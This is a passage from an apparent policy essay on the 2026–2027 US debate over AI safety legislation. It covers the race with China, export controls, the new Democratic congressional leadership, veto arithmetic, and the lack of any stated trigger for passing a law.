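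Johnson's argument is a strong one against a 60-day speed limit that binds only American labs. Amodei can't easily dismiss it, because he takes the race as seriously as Johnson does. In his June essay, he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He would protect the American lead in other ways, chiefly by keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. He credits existing export controls with much of that lead. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has opposed him on China all year. In early December, Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, the Associated Press reported.

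Some safety rules would help preserve the American lead. Anthropic's June proposal, for example, would require labs to protect their model weights from theft. A foreign government that stole the weights of the best American model could close the gap in a day, so a lab that skimped on security to move faster might lose more time than it saved.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators test the models before launch, and Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the American frontier. Yet when Trump called AI fears a hoax in September, he wrote that President Xi had "just announced that China will be doing absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way.

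This shows an AI industry can compete under a system of government approval. It doesn't show that the duties American labs are asking for would be a light burden, because the Chinese tests deal largely with political content and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. Nothing in those 2023 rules would slow a Chinese lab's internal use of AI to build better AI, the activity Amodei most wants to limit.

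### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so different people will decide what reaches the floor. House Democrats voted 251 to 11 to nominate Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker (Mesa, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, 2026). On September 13, the day Johnson told CNN that safety was the labs' responsibility, Jeffries called for "decisive action now" to slow AI development (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

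Chuck Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland by 38 votes to 12 on December 1 to become Senate majority leader (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen had promised "enforceable guardrails today" and, later, a framework that could keep up with AI. He also wanted compulsory independent evaluations and a joint committee of both houses (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). This two-stage plan is a reasonable response to Collingridge, since Congress would set basic duties before it understood everything. He lost, but said he would work with Schumer.

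Schumer's position is less definite. In September he asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The closed forums he ran in 2023 produced recommendations but no safety law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake and want the next round held in public. They cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about losing control of a model.

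Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates on November 19 that the Senate was acting "too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress and suggested that the Senate create a select committee on AI and consider banning recursive self-improvement. A new committee could give senators the expertise that Johnson says they lack, but setting it up could also become a reason to wait.

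In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who would compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Hickenlooper put the party's likely total in the Senate at no more than 56 seats, so even a united party would have to win over at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans if every senator voted, and a two-thirds vote in the House.

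McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, his veto of the annual defense bill in January 2021. That bill included an AI law that required NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. Democrats could likewise attach safety duties to a defense bill that many Republicans would want to pass anyway.

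### Has anyone said when the wait would end?

According to Murphy, Johnson told CNN in September that the labs "need to come together in a meeting with us" and work out the right balance. They met at the White House 16 days later, but Johnson still didn't say what would count as the solution he was waiting for.

Sacks came closer to saying when to legislate in June, when he said the country should act if there was "actually a problem". OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face the next month, but Sacks still hasn't explained what sort of problem would justify a law. Tillis and the Accord allow for later legislation but set no date for it. Trump's condition about not falling behind China limits what a law could contain but doesn't determine when Congress should pass one.

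The closest thing to a deadline is mid-February 2027, when the administration's task force is due to finish, but the task force could recommend waiting longer. None of the four men appears to have named an accident, a broken promise or a date that would end the wait for rules.

Johnson or Trump could easily say, for example, that Congress should legislate if a company that signed the Accord fails to adopt minimum safety standards by January 31, or if a lab ignores a serious danger that an auditor finds. The Clinton administration attached a similar warning to its internet privacy policy in 1997. A public condition like this would give the labs a reason to keep their promises and let voters judge whether the labs had used the extra time well.
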